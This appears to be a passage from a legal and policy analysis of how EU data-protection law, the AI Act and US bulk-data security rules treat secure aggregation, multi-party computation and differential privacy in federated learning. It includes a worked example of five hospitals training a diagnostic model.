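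Unlike Deloitte, which could read the comments but didn't know who had written them, Server A may know exactly whose phone sent the share but can't read what it contains. The phone's IP address can itself be personal data, however well the protocol hides the input. Whether the share is personal data depends on whether the operator could reasonably recover the information hidden in it. The EDPB takes a similar approach to encryption. It says encryption can support anonymisation by limiting access to readable data, but the assessment must consider whether anyone with access to the encrypted data could decrypt it, including by breaking the cipher.

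Even if the inference is right, it may help few operators. The EDPB says that a processor must assess data from the controller's point of view. If hospitals hire a company to run server A, and the updates are personal data for the hospitals, the shares are personal data for the company too. An independent research institute that receives data for its own purposes can make its own assessment, but a company that only adds up shares for someone else rarely has such purposes.

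An independent operator would still have to show that it is unlikely to obtain the missing share. Two-server systems often rely on the operators' promise not to collude, and the EDPB doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. A contract can only support technical measures, and it must be reliable, verifiable and enforceable. The EDPB also warns against relying on a lack of motive, because people may identify others by accident or under outside pressure.

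Weak security can also affect whether data are anonymous. In another of the EDPB's examples, a media company wants to share data that are anonymous unless someone combines them with information on the company's servers. Hackers could plausibly intercept the shared data and break into those servers, so the data are not anonymous for the hackers. The same would be true of secret shares held by two operators with poor security, because hackers could plausibly break into both and combine the shares.

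A dispute over Google's search data shows that the role of contracts in anonymisation is still uncertain. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the EDPB had accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for search data that Google must share with competitors, which the board called highly unique. Comments attached to the letter, which came from the board's chair (Talus, 2026), warn that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases, so operators of secure aggregation can't safely treat it as a precedent.

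The original data remain personal data for the controller, even if the shares are not personal data for the party that holds them. Under the Court's reasoning, a hospital that collects personal data from patients and plans to pass it on in shares would have to tell the patients who receives the shares.

### The total and the finished model

The EDPB dealt with finished models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

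The 2026 draft adds three criteria for any kind of data:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to one person.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can match a person's record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that depends on that person's own data and could affect their rights or interests.

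Data that meet all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, the controller must investigate further before deciding.

The No Inference criterion matters most for secure aggregation, because a total can reveal a single input. In an EDPB example, a company publishes the total pay of its six engineers, €550,000. An internal report shows that five of them earn €480,000 combined, so anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. If the report stays internal and nobody else can work out the sixth engineer's pay, the published total fails the criterion only for people who can see the report.

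A prediction about a person doesn't by itself show that the model contains personal data. Suppose a model trained on hospital records predicts that a new patient has a high risk of heart failure. The prediction is personal data, but it comes from a general pattern and not from that patient's record.

The EDPB suggests separating the two cases by comparing results produced with and without a person's records. An inference that works only when the records are included depends on them. Differential privacy is built on almost the same comparison, so it is a natural way to support a claim of anonymity, and it avoids retraining the model once for every patient. But *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), a guest post by Britain's data-protection regulator for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, warns against assuming that added noise makes an output anonymous,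 since the amount of noise has to be right.

The EDPB treats a dataset as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for everyone in it. A total that leaks little on average is therefore not anonymous if a patient with a rare disease stands out. But an attack doesn't count as effective if the attacker gets one person's salary right without being able to tell whose it is.

For a group of hospitals, these rules would probably lead to the following answers, which are inferences from the general test and not official rulings on secure aggregation:

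| Party | What it holds | Is it personal data for that party? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Patients' records and its own update | The records are. The update is if someone could reasonably extract information about a patient from it |
| Company that runs the server for the hospitals | Masked updates and their total | The hospitals' point of view decides |
| Independent holder of one share, with its own purposes | A random-looking number | Probably not, unless it could reasonably obtain the missing shares |
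| User of the finished model | The model, or access to it | Only if someone could reasonably extract data about a person in the training set |

### What regulators advise

In the European Union's TechDispatch, the EDPS and Spain's AEPD say that model updates and finished models can't be assumed to be anonymous. Controllers have to assess each case, starting when they design the system. The two authorities acknowledge that reconstructing training data from updates is complicated and works for only a fraction of the data. Where the risk exists, they recommend safeguards that include secure aggregation, MPC, trusted execution environments and differential privacy, alongside ordinary security measures. The document describes the technology and doesn't set out official EDPS policy.

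The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK version of the GDPR, gives more practical advice on MPC. The ICO says that MPC can help organisations show that they follow two of its principles, security and data minimisation, because the parties' inputs stay hidden and each party learns only its result. MPC can also limit the damage from a breach, because nobody stores all the information in one place. But MPC doesn't protect the output, so organisations must assess whether the output is personal data and should consider adding differential privacy.

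The ICO also advises organisations to decide how many shares someone should need to reconstruct an input, taking into account the risk of collusion, the number of parties, the calculation and how reliably the parties' systems stay available.

To reduce the risk of collusion, the ICO recommends access controls, logs, audits and strong contracts, particularly if several parties use the same infrastructure. It also points out that even a party that follows the protocol may learn something about another party's input from the result.

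Organisations should test the protocol against the kind of attacker it is meant to withstand. The ICO suggests testing what happens when a party submits corrupted inputs and whether the communication channels are secure. It also suggests limiting the permitted values and checking that the result is plausible, to catch errors in the hidden inputs.

An organisation without the expertise to run MPC can outsource the calculation, or run one server itself and hire a provider to run the other. Under the EDPB's approach, such a provider would normally be a processor.

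### Who is the controller when nobody sees the data?

In October 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wiewiórowski, wrote in *Secure multi-party computation* that the GDPR's drafters did not have this kind of joint computation in mind. He asked "Who is the controller when no one can see the data?" and whether the output of MPC can still be personal data. He said that authorities were working towards clearer guidance.

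A 2018 judgment cited in the EDPB's draft answers part of the first question. The case involved a German training company that ran a Facebook page and received only statistics about its visitors. The Court of Justice found that a party can be a joint controller without access to the personal data if it helps decide why and how to process them.

By that reasoning, hospitals that agree to train a model together would probably be joint controllers, even if none can read the others' updates. A keyboard company that decides what its users' phones train would also be a controller, although secure aggregation hides the individual updates from it.

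The legal roles of other participants are less clear. In several protocols, phones hold shares of one another's secrets or help to decrypt the total. Their owners don't choose the purpose of the processing and may not know that their phones are doing this. The EDPB's rule about acting on a controller's behalf makes no obvious exception for these owners, though it would be odd to treat each of them as a processor with legal duties towards thousands of strangers.

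### Articles 25, 32 and 35

Even if the data remain personal, secure aggregation and MPC can help a controller meet several duties. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default, so controllers must build safeguards into a system from the start and process only the data it needs. Secure aggregation fits this requirement well because it limits what the server can read. The AEPD presents secret sharing as an example of privacy by design.

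Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes) as examples. According to Lewis Silkin (2025), the EDPB treats pseudonymisation as an important security measure in its 2025 draft guidelines, which predate the SRB judgment. Masks and secret shares could serve a similar purpose. Their protection may weaken over time, so the controller has to review it. Wiewiórowski notes that quantum computers could undermine some of the cryptography behind MPC. This could affect masks if their seeds come from ordinary Diffie-Hellman key agreement and someone has stored the messages.

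Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The controller must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, what could go wrong and which safeguards would help. The EDPS and AEPD think federated learning can improve the result of this assessment when organisations process large amounts of sensitive data. The ICO advises controllers to consider attackers who observe a single client's update, follow the model over time or manipulate it. A group of five hospitals should therefore record who runs the server, how many parties would have to collude and what the total of only five updates might reveal.

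These techniques don't provide a lawful basis for using the data. Article 6 allows processing only on certain grounds, such as consent, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not outweigh. Health data also require a separate exemption under Article 9. A hospital that has no right to train a model on its patients' records doesn't gain one by masking the update, because the training itself uses personal data. Even anonymising data requires a lawful basis, although the EDPB presumes the original one applies if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and has the same purpose.

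Privacy techniques can still help a controller that relies on legitimate interest. The EDPB says that anonymising data immediately and deleting the originals counts in the controller's favour when it weighs its interests against people's rights. The controller must also describe the processing honestly, so it should not tell people that their data are "anonymous" or "de-identified" if those people remain identifiable.

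### The advertising industry's request

*Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 30-page guide that IAB Europe, the trade body for digital advertising, published on 12 November 2026. The guide asks authorities to treat privacy-enhancing technologies such as these as evidence of compliance, and at least as a mitigating factor when they set fines. It also asks them to accept that the technologies can tip a legitimate-interest assessment in an advertiser's favour.

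IAB Europe's members would benefit directly, because they could use more data without asking for consent and might pay smaller fines. Both of the guide's live examples involve technology from Google.

The request about fines is fairly modest, because Article 83 of the GDPR already requires authorities to consider a company's technical safeguards when setting a fine. Rewarding good safeguards could also encourage companies to invest in them. The request about legitimate interest goes further, because hiding data during a calculation doesn't show that the purpose is fair or that people would expect it.

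The ICO was more cautious in its 2024 guest post, saying that privacy-enhancing technologies are no "silver bullet" and that most of them still involve processing personal information, which must be done lawfully, fairly and transparently. The EDPB's draft also gives an example in which several websites send an advertising company their visitors' browsing histories under codes based on the visitors' devices. The company doesn't know anyone's name, but it can recognise people across the sites and choose which adverts to show them, so the data are personal.

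### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The package's amendments to the AI Act are already in force, but those to the GDPR are not. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. The Parliament, the Council and the Commission will then have to negotiate a final text.

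The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would change the definition of personal data, but EU member states want to keep the current one, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The member states would also add standards for pseudonymisation, which could eventually affect how authorities treat masked updates and secret shares.

The governments support a new article stating that controllers may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate AI. The privacy campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026) and argues that the changes create massive loopholes for AI. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* analyses the Commission's earlier wording and concludes that it would not create a new lawful basis or remove the need to weigh the controller's interests against people's rights. It also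 says that the right to object means little once a model has learned from someone's data, because there is no obvious way to remove that person's contribution. Secure aggregation doesn't solve this problem, since the hidden updates still shape the model.

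## How far do these techniques meet the EU's duties for high-risk AI?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk ones. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. It must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works and protect it against attack. The Act doesn't require secure aggregation or MPC, and using them isn't enough to meet any of these duties. They can help a provider show that its system protects privacy, but they make it harder to show that the training data were sound.

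### Which systems, and from when?

A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. Diagnostic software often qualifies because it counts as a medical device.

The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which duties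 it will relax for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. Medical devices may therefore face fewer duties.

Much of today's federated learning falls outside these rules. Predicting words on a phone keyboard isn't a high-risk use. The Act also exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which probably covers many hospital trials. That exemption would end once a hospital used the trained model in patient care.

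### Does the Act mention these techniques?

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the requirements for high-risk systems with the 2026 changes. None of these requirements mentions federated learning, secure aggregation, MPC, homomorphic encryption or differential privacy. The word "aggregation" appears in Articles 10 and 17, where it means a step in preparing data, like cleaning or labelling.

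The Act comes closest to describing these techniques in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law's aims and helps courts interpret it but doesn't create duties. The European Commission's *Recital 69* page lists measures that providers may take to comply with data-protection principles. Besides anonymisation and encryption, they include "technology that permits algorithms to be brought to the data", so that training doesn't require copying the raw data or sending them to another party.

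The recital's wording describes federated learning well. It fits MPC less well, because MPC usually does send the data, though in unreadable pieces. The recital doesn't mention hiding the updates. It does say that such technology leaves the Act's data governance rules unaffected, so a provider can't use federated learning as an excuse for not knowing what is in its training data.

Technical standards could eventually be more specific. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the duties it covers. In May 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put two drafts out for comment, *AI Risk Management* and *prEN 18282*, which covers cybersecurity. They plan to publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 and the risk-management standard in March. Germany's standards body, DIN (2026), took comments on the risk-management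 draft until 11 November. The formal vote on CEN's *EN 18286*, which covers quality management, closed in June 2026, but its catalogue entry still lists it as "Not Harmonized". The Commission has also requested a standard on the quality and governance of data sets, to support Article 10.

The cybersecurity draft's definitions count membership inference as an attack on confidentiality, but they have no entry for federated learning, MPC or differential privacy. The detailed measures could still recommend such techniques. For now, providers have to work from the wording of the Act.

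### Article 9 and leaks during training

Under Article 9, a provider must manage risk throughout the system's life:

1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. It estimates those risks, including under foreseeable misuse, and updates its analysis with experience gained after release.
3. It adopts measures against the risks and considers how the measures affect one another.
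4. It tests the system against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance.
5. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

The provider must first remove or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds controls for the risks it can't remove, and gives users the information and training they need. Secure aggregation is a design measure because it stops the server from reading updates, instead of relying on the operator's promise not to read them.

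Article 9 less clearly covers the risk of a server reading updates. Its first step concerns risks from using the system, but the server receives updates before the system is finished. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. These activities must still comply with other EU law, so on this reading the GDPR would govern leaks during training.

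Other arguments favour a wider reading. The provider must manage risk over the whole life cycle, data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and many privacy risks can be reduced only by decisions made before release. Article 2(8) also can't exempt everything that happens before release from the Act, because Article 10 regulates training data. CEN-CENELEC's risk-management draft supports both readings, as it refers to risks "associated with the use of AI systems throughout their life cycle".

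The narrower reading fits the text better when the leak happens entirely during development, such as when a server's operator reads an update. But if the finished model has memorised a patient's scan, anyone who uses the model might extract it, so the risk arises in use and Article 9 covers it. The exclusion is also harder to rely on if hospitals keep training the system after its release. A provider can avoid much of this uncertainty by assessing leaks that occur during training alongside other risks, since it may need to examine them under the GDPR anyway.

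The duty to consider how measures affect one another is important here because secure aggregation prevents the server from checking individual updates for poisoning. Adding noise protects patients' privacy but can also make a model less accurate, as it did in the Swedish heart-disease trial. A missed diagnosis can harm a patient, so the provider of a diagnostic system can't choose the amount of noise on privacy grounds alone.

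The Act sets no maximum for ε, the measure of privacy loss. The draft standard would require providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify the levels. A provider could, for example, require in advance that an attacker who wrongly identifies 1% of outsiders as members of the training data correctly identify no more than 3% of the real members. Differential privacy with an ε of 1 and a negligible δ would meet this criterion. A membership test could then reveal mistakes in the software, although passing it wouldn't prove that the guarantee holds.

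### Article 10 and data the provider can't see

Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must know where the data came from and check it for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

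Article 10 allows data sets to meet the standard in combination, so no single hospital in a federated project needs a representative set of patients. It also doesn't explicitly require the provider to look at each record itself, so hospitals could carry out the checks under common rules and report the results.

Secure aggregation can help with some of these checks. Suppose five hospitals count their scans by age group and mask the counts so that the provider sees only the totals. The provider learns that only 300 of 50,000 scans come from people under 40, a gap that it must address. It doesn't learn each hospital's counts, and no patient's record leaves a hospital.

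Totals are less useful for finding errors. Suppose each of the five hospitals has a second doctor check 200 labels. Four hospitals find no mistakes and the fifth finds 20. The combined error rate is 2%, which might look acceptable, but the fifth hospital's rate is 10%. The provider should therefore ask each hospital for its own error rate, which would reveal little about any patient.

The provider also has to rely on hospitals to do the checks properly. It could send an auditor to each site to examine a random sample of records under the hospital's supervision. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides what a hospital sends to the server, not the records on the hospital's own computers.

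### What an assessor may inspect

A notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority, often has to assess a regulated product before it can go on sale. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out the powers that the amended Act gives these bodies over AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Where relevant and necessary, a notified body must get full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a secure remote connection. It can demand further tests or carry them out itself and, as a last resort, ask for the model and its parameters.

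A provider that has never had access to the hospitals' data can't pass that access on. It should therefore write the assessor's access into its contracts with the hospitals before training starts. Notified bodies may also visit the premises where development takes place, which in federated learning arguably include the hospitals. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects access to manufacturers' data in line with the GDPR, and to independent, well-documented data for extra tests if necessary.

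Remote access could satisfy both the assessor and the hospitals, because the assessor can examine records without anyone copying them to a central server, although one more organisation then sees patients' data. Annex VII doesn't mention individual updates, and after secure aggregation the provider has no readable copies of them to hand over.

If the training data turn out not to meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply for a new assessment. It can't subtract one hospital's contribution instead, because it never saw that hospital's updates and every later training round built on them.

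Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements, and the provider must keep it for ten years after release. For secure aggregation, useful records would include the protocol version, the threshold, the hospitals in each round, the noise settings and the test results. The provider shouldn't keep masks or secret shares, which could later expose the updates.

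Some of this information may have to come from the company that supplies the aggregation software. Under Article 25(4), the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This duty doesn't apply to suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence, so a provider that uses such a tool can read the code but can't count on its developers to help with the assessment.

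### Article 15 and attacks from inside

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph first requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Secure aggregation mainly guards instead against the server's operator, an authorised participant who might read the updates without altering anything.

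The paragraph then lists attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including data poisoning and "confidentiality attacks", without specifying who the attacker must be. Recital 76, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to "malicious third parties" but also gives membership inference as an example. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft defines a confidentiality attack broadly enough to include reconstructing training data, but a note to the definition describes such attacks as exploiting a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. That description fits someone who queries the finished model better than a server operator who reads an update during training.

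Secure aggregation still contributes to cybersecurity, because an unauthorised third party who breaks into the server would find only masked updates and totals. Attacks on the finished model fit Article 15 more easily, and the relevant safeguard against them is differential privacy.

Poisoning is a harder case because the Act calls for measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it, and secure aggregation hinders detection. The draft standard also defines model poisoning more broadly than the Act, which mentions only pre-trained components. The draft's definition includes manipulation of the training process, so it would cover a hospital that sends a malicious update.

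The draft lets a provider use alternative measures if a particular technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies them in its documentation. The provider could combine proofs that updates are within a length limit, checks at each hospital and tests of every new version of the model. The draft also has sections on testing resistance to poisoning, testing confidentiality and setting criteria for passing, so a provider would need test results as well as a description of its protocol.

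The 2026 amendments confirm that if a high-risk system meets the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the risk assessment for these systems should also consider fundamental rights where relevant. But the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to medical devices, so most diagnostic systems can't use this route.

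### Article 4a and secret shares

To check whether a system works worse for some groups, a provider may need data on ethnicity, health or other characteristics that the GDPR protects especially strictly. Article 4a of the AI Act, which replaced Article 10(5) in 2026, allows providers to use such data in exceptional cases. It already applies, so that providers can look for bias before their other duties begin. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems and those that develop or use other AI systems.

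The use of the data must be strictly necessary for detecting or correcting bias, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and "state-of-the-art security and privacy-preserving measures" protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- The data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties".
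- The organisation deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

MPC and secure aggregation could reasonably count as state-of-the-art measures, though Article 4a's only example is pseudonymisation. Suppose five hospitals want to know whether a system misses more patients from a minority group. Each has only about ten such patients with the disease, too few to draw a conclusion. They add up their masked figures and find that the system missed 15 of 50 patients (30%), compared with 100 of 1,000 (10%) in the majority group. Each hospital uses only its own patients' records, and the others learn only the totals.

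This doesn't work if the hospitals know the diagnoses but only a statistics office knows the patients' ethnicity. Someone then has to match the records person by person. With MPC, the hospitals and the office could send secret shares of their records to two independent servers, which would compute the rates without reading any record. But sending the shares might break the rule against transmitting data to other parties.

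On a strict reading, Article 4a bans the hospitals and the office from sending the shares to the operators, because together the shares contain the sensitive data. The ban covers transmission as well as access, so it doesn't matter that the recipients can't read what they receive. The two operators could also recover all the data if they colluded.

A reading based on the rule's purpose would allow the data to be split into shares among operators. The words "or otherwise accessed" suggest that the rule is about other parties gaining access to the data, and an operator with one random-looking share hasn't gained access. It would also be odd for the Act to require state-of-the-art privacy measures and then forbid one of the strongest. The strict reading could even stop a provider from storing the data with an ordinary cloud company, unless "other parties", which the Act doesn't define, excludes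 companies that only act on the provider's instructions.

Both readings are inferences from the text. The second makes better sense of the article as a whole, but the first is closer to its literal wording. An organisation that relied on the wrong one would have no legal basis under Article 4a for using the data. It is safer to keep sensitive records where they are and exchange only totals. If that is impossible, the organisation should consult its data-protection authority before sending any shares.

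### Five hospitals and one diagnostic system

Suppose a company wants to sell a system that looks for signs of lung cancer on chest scans. Five hospitals train it together, and a contractor runs the server. The company is the provider, and its duties apply from 2 August 2028 because the system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The settings below are examples, since the Act doesn't prescribe any.

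The hospitals use the version of the 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues that protects against a malicious server. The company wants it to stay secure even if two hospitals collude with the contractor. The threshold *t* must satisfy 2*t* > 5 + 2, so the smallest possible value is four. At most one hospital can then be absent from a round. A threshold of five would protect against three colluding hospitals, but a network failure at any hospital would stop the training.

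Even with a correct threshold, five is a small cohort. The contractor could falsely report that one honest hospital had dropped out. The total would then cover four hospitals, and the two that collude could subtract their own updates, leaving the sum of the two remaining honest hospitals' updates. In Elkordy and colleagues' formula, the first term of the leakage limit is 0.5 bits per direction and round for two honest hospitals, compared with 0.16 bits for five.

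The company therefore needs noise as well, and must plan for the same worst case. If it can rely on only two hospitals, each hospital must add half of the required variance. When all five take part honestly, the total variance is 2.5 times what is needed, so the noise's standard deviation is about 1.6 times as large as necessary. The company should test how many cancers the system misses with this much noise. It also has to state whether ε applies to one patient or to a hospital's whole contribution, because the same value gives a very different guarantee in each case.

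Poisoning is more of a concern here than among thousands of phones because one hospital makes up 20% of the cohort. Lycklama and colleagues got reassuring results for length limits in tests where attackers controlled a much smaller share, so the company can't rely on a limit alone.

An assessor could ask for the following evidence:

| Risk | Safeguard | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
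| The contractor reads one hospital's update | Secure aggregation with a threshold of four | Threat model, calculation of the threshold, minimum of four hospitals per round, independent check of keys and software | Three hospitals collude with the contractor, or the hospitals' software leaves out the masks |
| The contractor sends an altered model | Hospitals compare signed fingerprints of the model, and experts review each version | Log of fingerprints, review reports, tests with altered models | Every hospital receives the same harmful model and the reviewers miss the change |
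| The total or the finished model reveals a patient | Noise from every hospital | ε and δ over all rounds, whom they protect, number of honest hospitals assumed, membership tests that include patients with rare conditions | The leakage that ε still permits, and errors in the software |
| A hospital sends faulty or poisoned updates | Checks at each site, a proven length limit, tests of every version on scans from other hospitals | Error rates by site, reasons for the limit, tests with one malicious hospital out of five | Backdoors that the test scans don't trigger, and mistakes that produce updates of normal size |
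| The data don't represent future patients | Common data rules, masked counts, tests for bias | Combined counts by group, known gaps, access to records at each site | Groups too small to test, and errors that all five hospitals share |
| Noise makes the system miss cancers | A minimum accuracy that the company sets before choosing ε | Results with and without noise, for each patient group | Missed cancers within the accepted limit |

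The company then has to judge the overall residual risk, and it can't do so by accepting each row separately. More noise would reduce the risk of revealing a patient but increase the number of missed cancers. Letting the contractor see individual updates would make poisoning easier to detect but remove the protection in the first row. An assessor could reasonably ask why the company chose secure aggregation over an alternative, such as testing each hospital's updates inside protected hardware.

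The assessment also has to account for changes to the system. If a sixth hospital joins, protection against two colluding hospitals requires a threshold of five, and the calculations for noise and poisoning change too. Under the Act, a change after release counts as a substantial modification if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. A company that expects to add hospitals should therefore include the new settings and tests of them in its first assessment.

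## How do data-security rules outside Europe treat them?

Under the GDPR, a masked update may be personal data for one holder and not for another. The closest American rule, 28 CFR Part 202, is narrower in scope but stricter about encryption. Since April 2025, the Justice Department has used it to restrict deals that could give certain foreign governments bulk data on Americans. The rule still applies if the data is hidden, though hiding it can be a condition for allowing a deal.

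### Who and what the US rule covers

The rule applies to six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also applies to "covered persons", who include companies based in those countries, foreign companies at least half owned by them, and foreigners who mainly live there. Citizenship alone doesn't make someone a covered person, so a Russian who lives in the EU normally isn't one.

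Most data count only in bulk. The thresholds apply to everything that one American party makes available to the same foreign party within 12 months:

| Type of data | Covered if it concerns more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as data on proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
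| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a social security number | 100,000 people |

There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites, or for sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government staff.

The restrictions depend on the type of deal as well as the data. An American company may not sell or license bulk data to a covered person, which the rule calls data brokerage. Supplier, employment and investment agreements are "restricted", meaning they can go ahead if the American party meets security requirements set by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If these agreements involve bulk genomic or similar biological data, the rule bans them too unless an exemption or licence applies.

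### Encrypted data are still covered

The rule covers bulk data "regardless of whether the data is anonymized, pseudonymized, de-identified, or encrypted". The required security measures also don't count in deciding whether a foreign party has access.

In one of the Justice Department's examples, a genomics clinic stores encrypted data with an American cloud company, which hires IT staff in a country of concern. The staff can access the files only in encrypted form, but hiring them is still a prohibited transaction.

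CISA's *Notice of Availability of Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) explains this approach on the grounds that encryption and de-identification don't always work and that others can sometimes reverse them. Licata (2026), who helped to run the programme at the Justice Department, adds in *Closing the Front Door* that data can be dangerous even without names. Licata cites a New York Times investigation of 50 billion supposedly anonymous location records, in which reporters followed a Secret Service agent's movements closely enough to work out where the president had been.

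Another of Licata's examples is more troubling for secure aggregation. In 2018 the fitness app Strava published a map of its users' combined activity, which revealed the layout of military bases in Afghanistan and Syria. A secure sum of visits to each square on a map could hide each user's route and still reveal the bases, and a foreign intelligence service may want only that overall pattern.

### What CISA requires

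CISA's *Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025) starts with general security duties, all compulsory. For example, an organisation must update its inventory of IT equipment every month, keep access logs for at least 12 months, and fix known exploited flaws in internet-facing systems within 45 days. It must also assess whether it protects the data sufficiently.

The organisation then chooses a combination of measures for the data themselves:

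- **Reducing or masking data**, for example by aggregating or de-identifying them.
- **Encryption**, with the keys kept apart from the data, outside countries of concern and out of reach of covered persons.
- **Privacy-enhancing technologies**, such as homomorphic encryption or differential privacy.
- **Access controls** that keep covered persons away from the data.

Together, these measures must "fully and effectively prevent access" by covered persons to data that are linkable, identifiable, unencrypted or decryptable with commonly available technology. A covered person may therefore receive data protected in this way. In an example from CISA's notice, an American organisation stores encrypted data with a cloud provider based in a country of concern. The rules still cover the data, but the deal can proceed if the organisation meets all the requirements, including those on keys.

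CISA requires a sufficient combination of measures, and its examples rely on encryption, de-identification, aggregation or access controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *How Existing Security Frameworks Can Help Meeting Bulk Data Rule Security Requirements* says that companies must use privacy-enhancing technologies, which seems too strong.

CISA's security requirements don't name secure aggregation or MPC, though both fit the broader term "privacy preserving computation". According to Perkins Coie's *CISA Security Requirements for Restricted Data Transactions Under New DOJ Rule*, the agency's consultation asked how to define these technologies further. The final requirements still give only a few examples.

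It does set two limits. The technology must not give covered persons information that they could reasonably use to reconstruct the data, including by linking it with other data. A covered person also may not take part in a privacy-preserving computation "that requires trusted parties". CISA doesn't define trusted parties, but many of the protocols described earlier depend on some participants not colluding.

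### Would masked updates be enough?

Suppose an American company coordinates training at four American hospitals, each with 4,000 patients, and hires a Chinese cloud company to run the server. The server receives only masked updates and their total. Neither the rule's definitions nor CISA's requirements mention model updates, so the following analysis is inference.

The contract makes this a restricted transaction if the updates count as health data, because the project involves 16,000 patients. The company could argue that they don't, since the rule excludes data that don't relate to an individual. But the masks wouldn't help this argument, because safeguards don't count when determining access. The company would have to show that even the unmasked updates reveal nothing about any patient, and research on reconstruction attacks gives it little reason to assume that. It would be safer to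 treat the updates as covered and follow CISA's requirements.

Whether the project could then go ahead would depend on what the Chinese company does:

| Role of the Chinese company | Would it probably meet CISA's requirements? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up updates under homomorphic encryption, while the hospitals keep the key | Yes, if the other requirements are met | It never holds a key or sees a readable total |
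| Runs the server in the 2017 secure aggregation protocol | Doubtful | It sees the total and recovers some of the secrets behind the masks |
| Runs one of two servers that hold shares | Probably not | Privacy depends on the two operators not colluding |
| Hosts a trusted execution environment that decrypts the updates | Doubtful | The keys and the data are in the same machine, under its physical control |

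The second case depends on what counts as an encryption key. To unmask the total, the server recovers either a self-mask seed or a private masking key for each client. On a strict reading, this breaks CISA's rule that covered persons must not have access to keys. The company could reply that neither secret alone would expose an update while the protocol works as intended. But the protection also depends on the server not colluding with too many clients, so the ban on computations that require trusted parties could still apply.

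CISA also requires aggregates to include at least as many records as the threshold for bulk data, which here means more than 10,000 patients. A total from all four hospitals covers 16,000 patients and one from three hospitals covers 12,000, so both are large enough. But if the inputs haven't changed, subtracting one from the other gives the total for a single hospital with only 4,000 patients. The company would therefore have to control which totals the server receives, as well as how many patients each one covers.

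CISA says that noise, if used, must be sufficient to prevent reconstruction, but it doesn't set a value for ε. Preventing reconstruction may not be enough, because someone who learns that a person's record was used to train a cancer model learns something about that person's health, even without recovering the record. The company should therefore also test for membership inference.

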